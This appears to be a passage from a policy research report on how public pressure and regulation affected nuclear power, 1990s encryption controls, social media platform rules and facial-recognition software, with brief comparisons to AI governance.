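Nordhaus later made a stronger case against regulation in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. He argues that American costs jumped twice, each time after a major change in the rules. The first jump followed *Calvert Cliffs*, a 1971 federal appeals court ruling that required the Atomic Energy Commission to apply a new environmental law fully when licensing reactors. Nordhaus says that licensing then stopped for two years, and that plants finished under the new rules took more than two years longer and cost about 25 per cent more. Regulation could therefore have contributed to the collapse in orders,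 although the accident came too late to do so. But utilities ordered many reactors in the three years after the ruling, which suggests that it did not deter them at first.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to measure the causes directly. They began with the overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest) of 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Changes of design don't fully explain the increase, because costs also rose within all four of the most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

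They then used a government database to divide the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 items, and calculated each item's share of the change in total cost between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Safety rules probably caused some of this, since new rules meant more design work and inspection. In 1988 the database's compilers listed many causes, including new regulations, rework, overcautious management and low morale, but did not say how much each contributed.

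Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They calculated how much the cost rose between 1976 and 2017 because of changes in the amount of each material used, its price, and the wages paid to install each cubic metre. They then used patents, journal papers and worker surveys to assign these changes to broader causes. About 30 per cent of the increase came from safety inspection and quality control interfering with work on the site. Another 30 per cent or so came from research and development, including new designs, and most of the rest came from declining worker performance.

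This 30 per cent is probably the best available estimate of the effect of safety requirements, but it covers only the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The estimate could be too low, because some of the new designs were also meant to improve safety. About 80 per cent of the increase came after 1987, long after utilities had stopped ordering, so it is little help in explaining why they stopped.

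There is good evidence of bad management too. Many utilities started construction with as little as 10 per cent of the design finished. In interviews about plants of that period, skilled workers reported being unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. Some builders did much better under the same regulator. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida was under construction during the accident, but it took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The most expensive plants of the time cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

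However, bad management and changing rules made each other worse. A builder with an unfinished design had to redo more work when the NRC changed a requirement, and the same builder would have looked more competent under stable rules. The rate at which workers installed steel and concrete fell most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, which is hard to explain by bad management alone.

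### France and Germany

France expanded nuclear power instead of giving up on it, which suggests that reactors were not bound to become too expensive. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, without a public or parliamentary debate. The state-owned utility adapted a Westinghouse design and built it repeatedly. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that reactors in the main French series typically took 65 to 90 months to build, while American ones routinely took 150 to 200. France had large anti-nuclear protests too, but it now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors.

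The French case shows that a determined government could keep building reactors with similar technology. It is weaker evidence about the effect of safety rules, because France also had a single state-owned customer, central planning and repeated designs. French costs also rose with each new type of reactor, though by much less than in the United States.

Germany used similar reactors but eventually closed them all. A local protest against a planned plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. No reactor construction started after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power slowly, and Angela Merkel's government later reversed the decision. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and huge protests followed in Germany. Merkel's government decided to close every reactor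 by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023, slightly late because of the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Construction costs can't explain Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants, because it had already built them. Slow demand can't explain it either, because the plants supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010 and other power stations had to replace them. Public opposition and political choice clearly changed the outcome. Fukushima's effect is less clear, since Germany had already chosen once to leave nuclear power and a later government might have done so again. In that case, the accident only brought the closures forward.

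### Was nuclear power a resisted temptation?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a project on technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but held back from because they worried about harming others. The project is narrower than Maas's list of abandoned technologies because it focuses on cases where people gave up something valuable. Besides nuclear power, it covers geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

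AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) argues that several countries avoided nuclear power at great expense. For Germany, it cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who estimated the yearly effects of shutting about half the country's reactors. They estimated that the shutdowns raised operating costs by $1.6 billion, caused $1.8 billion of damage through extra carbon emissions, and led to 1,100 additional early deaths from air pollution. They estimated the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents at about $0.2 billion.

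AI Impacts made its own estimate for the United States, assuming that under better regulation nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity supply, Americans would save about $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. If it replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and Americans would avoid about 2,000 early deaths.

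The American estimate depends heavily on the claim that regulation made reactors expensive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold, which would make it responsible for nearly the whole increase. The work of Eash-Gates and colleagues does not support a share that large. Part of the calculation also assumes that the United States could build at South Korean prices. Those prices come from the unaudited data that Koomey and colleagues warned about, and from a country where one company designs, builds and runs all the plants.

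A more basic objection is that if reactors were expensive mostly for other reasons, and demand was weak anyway, American utilities were declining a bad investment rather than resisting a temptation. AI Impacts partly accepts this. Its main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have made money from the benefits, since a utility does not get paid for the deaths that cleaner air prevents. The objection is much weaker for Germany, where the reactors were already running.

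The most plausible explanation of the American case is therefore that weak demand and tighter regulation would each have stopped most new orders, at least in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Even without the accident and the new rules, most utilities would have had too much capacity and very expensive credit. They would still have faced rising costs and uncertain licences if demand had held up. Regulation probably had a larger separate effect on plants already under construction. It may also have mattered more later, when demand had caught up with capacity and utilities could have returned to nuclear power.

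### Why pressure could work on reactors

Public opposition in the United States worked mostly through regulators, courts and state governments, and rarely won national votes. Several features of nuclear power made these routes possible.

A reactor stays in one place for decades, so opponents can protest at the site and recruit people who live nearby. In the early 1960s, before there was much of a national movement against nuclear power, local protests led a utility to cancel a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. States also had a say over sites. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear plants until the state was satisfied that certain conditions had been met, including one on the disposal of nuclear waste.

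Every plant also needed its own licences, and each licence gave opponents a chance to object. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how campaigners against the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire taught themselves reactor engineering and regulatory law to challenge each plant's specific faults. A court ruling such as *Calvert Cliffs* could delay the whole industry.

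Long construction made delay expensive. Interest made up about 65 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35 per cent a decade earlier. Delay had suited the carmakers, who could keep selling their existing models while they argued about the exhaust limits. But a utility with a half-built reactor could not sell power from it and owed more interest every month, so opponents could do the utility serious financial harm by delaying construction, even if they never won a case.

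AI Impacts expects some of the lessons from its cases to apply to AI in any event, and those from nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI systems need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. Even then, a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can recognise a reactor under construction.

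## Encryption in the 1990s: programmers and columnists against government policy

In the early 1990s the United States government tried to control strong encryption, which scrambles messages and calls so that outsiders cannot understand them. Carmakers and electric utilities needed official approval before they could sell a car or run a reactor, but one programmer could write encryption software at home and give it away. Officials wanted the public to use encryption only in a form that the police could still unscramble. By January 2000 they had given up this aim, along with most of the export limits that supported it. Programmers, columnists, researchers and software companies had all opposed the policy, and accounts differ on which of them mattered most.

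### A chip with a spare key

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number to try, so longer keys are safer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

American law classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it at home but needed a State Department licence to export it, and rarely got one for ordinary products with keys longer than 40 bits. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) quotes a campaign group's explanation that the limit was whatever could be broken by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one to Americans as well.

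In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed a substitute, the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, a Clipper phone sent out the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the copy, recover the key for the call and listen. Storing spare keys for the authorities became known as key escrow.

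The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, called Clipper a "voluntary program", but manufacturers had commercial reasons to volunteer. The White House told the Attorney General to buy the devices with money from confiscated assets. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that companies could also export Clipper products freely, while other strong encryption stayed under the arms rules. AT&T put Clipper into its device and recalled the original models. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, adds that the FBI had prepared a memorandum to AT&T citing civil and criminal penalties. Political pressure changed the product's design without any new law.

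### Programmers, critics and a flaw

Programmers had started publishing strong encryption before Clipper existed. In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added language to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages. The language never became law, but it alarmed Philip Zimmermann, a computer scientist who was writing an encryption program for email and files. He sped up his work and released the program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), for free that year. Zimmermann said he would share it only with Americans, but it quickly spread around the world. In 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement, US Customs began investigating whether somebody had illegally exported it.

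Public criticism of Clipper began within weeks of the announcement. Computer companies and privacy groups wrote to President Clinton in May 1993, and when the government invited comments that summer, only two of the 320 replies were favourable. Critics asked why criminals would use a phone that the police could unlock, and why foreigners would buy one for which Washington held the keys. Time (1994) reported that the administration ignored nine months of such objections. On 4 February 1994 it made Clipper a federal standard. In its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), the White House gave as its reason that terrorists and drug dealers could use encryption too.

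Ten days later William Safire attacked the plan in his New York Times column. Safire (1994), in *Sink the Clipper Chip*, compared it to giving the government duplicate keys to every home. He predicted that serious criminals would buy Japanese, German or Indian equipment, so the police could tap only honest Americans and a few foolish criminals. In a Time poll published in March, 80 per cent of respondents opposed Clipper after hearing what it was. More than 50,000 people signed an online petition against it, a very large number for the time.

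Safire's column probably had little effect of its own. Other critics had already made his main arguments, and the government kept promoting key escrow for more than three years after he wrote. The poll can't show whether he changed anyone's mind, because it was taken too soon after the column and too long after the wider campaign began.

The third kind of pressure came from research. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined a later device from the same family, which the NSA had given him. He found that a user could keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. The system therefore could not guarantee police access, which was its purpose, although the flaw did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* (Markoff, 1994) reported the finding on the front page of The New York Times on 2 June.

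### The retreat

Clipper depended on voluntary purchases, and few came from outside government. The Justice Department bought 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper phones at about $1,000 each, and Wired reported a government order for 50,000 devices. No other company ever made a full product with the chip, and in January 1995 an industry analyst called it dead.

The government continued to pursue key escrow, but now proposed that private firms hold the spare keys and that software replace the chip. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building products with key recovery, a new name for much the same thing. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to work on it, although it is unclear how many intended to build such products. The United States also asked other rich countries to adopt key escrow, but in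 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it outright. The administration gave up on key escrow around the end of that year, and on the export limits later.

| Date | Encryption that companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
| From late 1996 | Keys of up to 56 bits, if the company committed to key recovery |
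| Announced September 1998 | Keys of up to 56 bits, with no such commitment |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length, to most customers other than governments |

Federal prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann investigation in 1996 without giving a reason, so nobody can say whether they did so because of public criticism, weak evidence or the change in policy.

A court case threatened the export rules more directly. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, spent several years failing to get permission to export a short encryption program he had written. In February 1995 he sued the State Department. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the text in which programmers write software, is speech. She also held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Clinton moved control of civilian encryption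 exports to the Commerce Department. Patel found that department's rules unconstitutional too, but the government got her order suspended while it appealed. In May 1999 a panel of appeal judges sided with Bernstein. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it could do so.

Another programmer, Phil Karn, lost a similar case in Washington. Officials had let him export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. About 1,500 copies of the book had already sold overseas.

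### Which pressure mattered most

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for Clipper. Jarvis and Martin (2024), in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, disagree, because the government pursued key escrow for another three years and none of the people they interviewed named the flaw as decisive. The discovery may well have hastened the end of the chip, which was in trouble by early 1995, without ending the policy behind it. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his discovery. Software was making encryption almost free, while Clipper required people to buy special hardware.

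Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants, including officials, lobbyists and campaigners, about why the government had abandoned key escrow. Most said the main reason was the software industry's fear of losing foreign sales. American companies expected customers abroad to refuse products that the American government could unlock. Microsoft led the lobbying, mostly through trade associations. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said officials were more receptive to its arguments than to those about privacy.

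This is good evidence, but memories more than twenty years old can be wrong, and only a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached took part. Some had reason to exaggerate industry's influence, such as Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security and credited lobbyists he had worked with. McConnell and Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when Clipper began, had less reason to exaggerate it. Only Richard George of the NSA clearly disagreed. He thought industry had little influence and that the court rulings and public anger over privacy mattered more.

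The industry's prediction that foreigners would refuse key escrow was persuasive whether or not it was correct. Baker thinks companies might have made key escrow acceptable abroad, for example by storing Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, but "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim. The NSA had no credibility as a judge of markets. Other evidence made the industry's fear plausible. A trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones, and a 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

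Privacy campaigners probably could not have won alone, as Baker says, though he thinks they were formidable when combined with Silicon Valley. Their campaign is hard to separate from the industry's, since by his account Microsoft supported the civil liberties groups for its own business reasons. Industry money also partly funded the organisation that coordinated a 1997 report in which leading cryptographers explained the risks of key escrow. Jim Dempsey, who worked at that organisation, says the report stopped the government from telling people to trust its technical judgement.

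PGP had less direct effect than people might expect from its fame. Few people used it because it was so hard to use, and McConnell remembers it as "background noise" in policy discussions. Baker says the NSA would gladly have tolerated amateur programs if it could have kept every company with more than $10 million in yearly revenue out of the encryption business, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. PGP did help critics argue that export limits were pointless, but if Zimmermann had never released it, the trade association could still have made that argument by pointing to the foreign products.

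The industry's role in the final loosening of the export rules is less certain, because Jarvis and Martin's study is about key escrow and follows the court cases only to 1997. McConnell says that policy papers in his time never mentioned those cases. But by September 1999, when the White House announced that it would lift nearly all the limits, Bernstein had won before the appeal panel, and 258 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Either Congress or the courts might soon have forced the change, so by then it would probably have happened anyway. In that case, industry lobbying mainly determined how soon the government acted, although it had also helped win over Congress.

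### Weak encryption that outlasted the rules

Developers won only a partial victory. For most of the 1990s, the export limits led American engineers to build deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption for foreign customers, often alongside the strong version in the same software. Companies mostly stopped using the weak version after 2000, but some programs could still switch to it.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that made vulnerable browsers fall back on export-grade keys. Attackers could break these keys within hours and use them to steal passwords. (The keys were 512 bits long, but they belonged to a different type of encryption, which needs much longer keys for the same protection.) The flaw affected connections from Android and Apple devices to at least hundreds of thousands of websites. A similar attack, Logjam, followed in May.

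Engineers would have had no reason to create this weaker option without the export limits. They left it in place for about 15 years after the rules stopped requiring it, so regulation and, later, developers' own neglect both caused the failures of 2015.

Kehl and colleagues also credit the defeat of the controls with helping to start the internet economy, and name Amazon and eBay as companies that depended on secure payments. Bernstein points out on his cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. That was before the main export limits fell, and Americans had always been free to use strong encryption at home. Encryption also spread slowly after the limits ended. Monteiro cites a figure showing that in 2016 the standard method for securing web connections covered only 40 per cent of internet traffic. Apple, Google and WhatsApp made strong encryption the default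 for many users only from 2014, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance.

Snowden's documents also showed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. If so, the campaigners and companies of the 1990s changed the government's methods more than its aims.

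### Why software was harder to control, and how AI compares

Zimmermann needed no factory or licence to release PGP in the United States, so officials could not stop him by withholding approval, as they could with a car or a reactor. Once people abroad had copied the program, American officials could not recall it. They could control companies such as Microsoft and Lotus much more easily, because those companies sold products under their own names and had a lot to lose. The export limits therefore affected mass-market software for years but failed to contain free programs.

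Writers on AI have used this history as a warning since at least 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed the similarities between AI and encryption. Both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, and both have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) applies the comparison to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with suitable computers can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

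The comparison with encryption is weaker for training. One person could write a good encryption program on an ordinary computer, but training a frontier model takes a large number of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that model weights resemble encryption more than uranium-enrichment centrifuges, so governments should concentrate on the hardware, which they can inspect. United States export controls on AI chips follow a similar logic. Hardware controls have limits, and *Sovereign by necessity* warns that experts can take their knowledge to countries with better pay and more computing power. But the controls give a government a chance to act before a model exists, which it never had with PGP.

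## How companies responded to criticism: social media rules and facial recognition

An experiment can show whether a column changes readers' minds, because researchers choose at random who reads it. The poll that followed Safire's column against the Clipper chip could not show this. But a company may carry on as before even when its critics persuade readers, so the effect on companies needs separate evidence. The two best measurements concern social media platforms' rules and the accuracy of software that analyses faces.

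### Columns and their readers

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-eds on Public Opinion*, ran two experiments with about 3,500 people in all, one with members of the public recruited online and the other with journalists, academics and others whose work touches on policy. Some participants read one of five newspaper columns, on subjects such as a flat tax and health care for veterans, while a control group read none. On average, the readers moved towards the columnist's view, and a good part of the shift remained 30 days later. The professionals moved somewhat less than the public.

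Because the columns were assigned at random, they almost certainly caused the shift. Outside an experiment, however, many people would skip them. People can also say in a survey that they now favour a flat tax without doing anything about it. A company notices a change of opinion only when people act on it, for example by closing their accounts, refusing to work there or voting for a politician who promises a new law.

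A columnist may also persuade or alarm the few readers who run the company. This may have happened in 2023, when Microsoft restricted its Bing chatbot soon after a New York Times columnist described a disturbing conversation with it. In such a case, other readers' opinions would hardly matter, and an experiment on the public could not detect the column's effect on the company.

### News coverage and platform rules

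Researchers can measure how criticism affects companies by comparing when it appeared with when the companies made changes. Katzenbach (2024) announced such a study, written with Nahema Marchal and five other researchers, in *New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting*. He believed it was the first to measure on a large scale whether platforms respond to criticism.

Marchal and colleagues collected articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube published by 26 American and British news outlets between 2005 and the start of 2021. They kept 19,560 that named one of the platforms in the headline and discussed it as a company, rather than just as the place where something happened. They used a language-analysis program to check whether the opening sentences criticised the platform. It classed about a third as negative, most of them about Facebook.

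For data on the companies, the researchers used an archive of the platforms' published rules, including terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines. They counted 252 changes between 2007 and early 2021, excluding cosmetic edits. Facebook made 126 of these, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36, although the YouTube figure excludes changes to its community guidelines.

They then modelled the time between one rule change and the next. They assumed, borrowing from research on harmful substances, that exposure to criticism accumulates. One critical article may do nothing, but pressure builds as more appear. A rule change releases that pressure, so the count restarts from zero. They also allowed a week for companies to react.

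The results are hazard ratios. A hazard is the rate at which an event, here the next rule change, happens at a given moment if it has not happened yet. If a platform has a 10 per cent chance of changing its rules this week, a hazard ratio of 1.06 would raise that chance to about 10.6 per cent, and a ratio of 0.87 would lower it to about 8.7 per cent. A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship.

| Since the platform's last rule change | Hazard ratio for the next change |
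|---|---|
| Negative coverage, per unit | 1.06 |
| Other coverage, per unit | 0.97 |
| Total coverage, per unit | 0.98 |
| Coverage of regulatory action, per unit | 0.87 |
| A competitor changed its rules | 0.68 |

Marchal and colleagues define accumulated negative coverage by adding up the negative articles since the last change, which suggests that one unit is one article. Hazard ratios multiply, so ten more units would multiply the hazard by 1.06 to the tenth power, or about 1.8, raising the 10 per cent chance to about 18 per cent. However, each critical article also adds to total coverage, which has a hazard ratio of 0.98. If both variables count articles, ten more critical articles would multiply the hazard by only about 1.5.

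Either figure would mean a substantial effect, since about 26 negative articles appeared for every rule change. But the formula cannot hold for very heavy coverage. A hundred extra units would multiply the hazard by about 340, which is absurd for a company like Facebook that already changed its rules about every six weeks on average. The ratio gives the direction and rough size of the effect for moderate amounts of criticism.

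The ratio also varied with the time since the last change, but the model assumes that it stays constant. The relationship was strongest in the first three months after a change and had disappeared by about 32 weeks. Companies may respond to criticism while an issue is fresh and then learn to tolerate it, although the estimates for long gaps between changes are uncertain.

A more serious problem is that one event can produce both the negative coverage and the rule change. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused the personal data of Facebook users. Legislators, advertisers and users all reacted, and any of them could have pushed Facebook to change its rules. Marchal and colleagues controlled for total coverage, which should account for some of the effect of big events, and checked that rule changes did not themselves lead to negative coverage. They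 still say that their study, being observational, cannot establish cause.

They also found that criticism of a platform's policies and strategy had a ratio of 1.05, no higher than the overall figure. This makes the simplest causal explanation, that managers read complaints about their rules and fixed them, less likely, because such criticism should then have had more effect than criticism in general. Managers may have been protecting the company's general reputation, or the criticism and the changes may have shared a cause.

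The ratio of 0.87 is weak evidence that regulators make companies less likely to change their rules, because the variable counts news articles that mention any kind of regulatory action. An antitrust fine gets a lot of coverage but does not require a platform to rewrite its privacy policy. A company under investigation may also prefer to wait for the result before changing anything. But a single law can force a rewrite regardless of how many articles mention it. From May 2018, for example, the European Union's data protection law required companies to tell users more about how they handled personal data.

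The model also doesn't account for what the changes contained, so it treats stricter and looser rules alike and doesn't show whether a change met the critics' demands. In late October 2019, when Twitter and Facebook both faced criticism over false claims in political advertising, Twitter announced that it would ban political ads. Days earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had defended Facebook's decision to leave politicians' ads alone. A year later Facebook said it would temporarily stop running political ads after polls closed in the 2020 election, and it lifted this ban in March 2021. The two companies faced much the same criticism, so the difference between their first responses came largely from their managers' decisions.

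Later changes show how much can depend on who owns and runs a platform. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. *Two years after the takeover* (2024), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, lists the removal of a rule against misgendering trans people among the changes that followed. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, loosened its rules on hateful speech to permit, among other things, allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Each of these would have counted as just another policy change in the data, which end in early 2021 and so cannot show whether criticism still had the same relationship with rule changes under X's new management or Meta's new approach.

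### An audit that named three companies

Facial analysis software provides a clearer test of how companies respond to criticism, because critics measured a specific fault and researchers later measured it again. The software they tested labels the person in a photograph as male or female. Companies sold it as an online service that other developers could build into their products.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested facial analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries so that darker-skinned women would make up about a fifth of the faces, compared with 4.4 per cent in an older, widely used dataset. A dermatologist decided the final skin type labels.

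In April and May 2017, the three services mislabelled between 6 and 12 per cent of the faces overall, but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 21 to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. Poor photographs do not seem to explain the gap, because it also appeared among the South African politicians alone, whose official portraits were consistent and of high quality.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on 19 December 2017, without naming any company in it, so that the companies could respond before publication. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its software. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months and released theirs within a day of each other.

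For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs, which nobody had yet shared with the companies. They added Amazon and a small firm called Kairos to the companies tested.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
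| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The results for Amazon and Kairos, the two additional companies, suggest that general progress in facial analysis doesn't alone explain the fall in errors in the first three rows. The technology was improving quickly anyway, which should have helped all the companies. But Amazon's and Kairos's results for darker-skinned women in 2018 looked like those of the named companies in 2017. Amazon also had the staff and money to fix the problem as fast as Microsoft did.

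The comparison has serious limits as an experiment. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not measure how much either had improved. They also did not choose the companies at random, but picked Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the first audit. Kairos's founder, who called himself a minority founder in the field, said the issue affected him personally. Kairos's error rate suggests that a company can respond in public well before its product improves, or without it improving at all.

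IBM and Microsoft also said they had already begun to act. In Business Standard (2018), which reprinted the New York Times report, Microsoft said it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, and IBM promised a much better service that month. An IBM executive told MIT News that the new model used half a million balanced images and a different neural network. IBM might have done this in the two months after it received the paper, but some of the work probably started earlier. If so, the audit may have mainly changed when IBM released the model and how much attention it gave to darker-skinned women.

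Companies' own figures are a poor guide to how much they improved. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers for which its software gave a confidence score above 99 per cent.

The audit very probably caused part of the improvement, and perhaps most of it at Microsoft and Megvii. It was an unusually effective form of criticism. It gave engineers an error rate to reduce, which is much easier to act on than a columnist's claim that a platform harms democracy. It also named competitors side by side, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. The commercial cost of responding was low too, because fixing the errors for one group made the services more accurate overall.

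### What the companies fixed

Raji and Buolamwini created something like a second experiment when they published Amazon's results in 2019. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a later test on a different set of photographs, called CelebSET. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in labelling gender had shrunk to about half a percentage point for Amazon and a quarter of a point for Microsoft, both of which had released new versions after auditors published their results. Clarifai, another company, had a gap of 19 points on the same photographs. Amazon's large gap almost disappeared after critics named the company too, which strengthens the case that being named made a difference.

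In the same test, Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender labelling, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may only encourage companies to fix the tasks that were publicly audited.

Police use facial recognition to identify people rather than to label their gender, and a wrong match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, reported on 189 facial recognition programs. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The named companies' success at labelling gender is therefore weak evidence that identification had become safer.

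Correcting one fault can also create another. After critics asked for more varied data, IBM built a collection of photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr, to make its software work on more kinds of faces. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures but could not have known that a company would use them for facial recognition, and the collection led to complaints about privacy.

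Criticism has changed other products in a similar way. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of Twitter, which publicly acknowledged bias in its algorithm for cropping photo previews and stopped using it for most photos. The paper also points out that companies carry out most AI audits internally, so outsiders often never hear about them. Nobody can therefore say what share of audits leads to a change, or whether public audits do so more often than private ones.

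### Police use after June 2020

Some critics wanted the police to stop using facial recognition rather than adopt a more accurate version, because a system that identifies everyone equally well can also be used to track everyone. The demand was about who could use the technology, not how it was designed, and the largest companies resisted it for years.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photos of other people. Amazon replied that life would be much worse if society banned new technology because some people might abuse it. *Gender Shades* gave the campaigners further evidence. Shareholders cited it when they asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to the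 FBI and other federal agencies.

The companies changed course only in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June IBM said it would leave the market for general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a law regulating it.

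The protests explain the timing much better than the audits do, because all the companies had known about the errors for at least a year. But the audits and the ACLU's campaign had already established facial recognition as an example of racial bias. Without them, companies looking for a way to respond to the protests might have chosen something else. Neither kind of pressure would probably have been enough on its own.

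The companies gave up less business through these decisions than it might seem. Microsoft said at the time that it did not sell the technology to American police departments, so its promise did not end any existing sales to them. Amazon gave up more, because it had promoted Rekognition to the police and some departments were paying customers.

All three decisions have outlasted the protests in some form, though with gaps. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. The pause applied to matching faces in criminal investigations, but in January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons. Microsoft went further in 2022 and withdrew software features that guessed a person's gender, age or emotional state, although it had become much better at guessing gender after the audit. In 2024 it barred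 American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

IBM's position became less clear in 2023, when it won a contract to build a biometric system for the British government. The plans for later stages included matching faces for immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise, which concerned general-purpose facial recognition and mass surveillance, but critics thought the distinction was too convenient.

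American police could also turn to other suppliers. Clearview AI, a start-up that had collected billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them, kept selling its search service to police. The three large companies' restraint therefore changed who supplied the technology more than whether the police had it. A law would have applied to Clearview too, which is one reason campaigners wanted legislation rather than promises.

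San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville in Massachusetts had already banned their own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. A federal bill introduced in 2020 would have imposed a moratorium, but Congress never passed it. Some state restrictions did not last. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Virginia largely prohibited local police from using the technology in 2021, then allowed it again under certain conditions a year later. The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

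## United States export controls on AI chips

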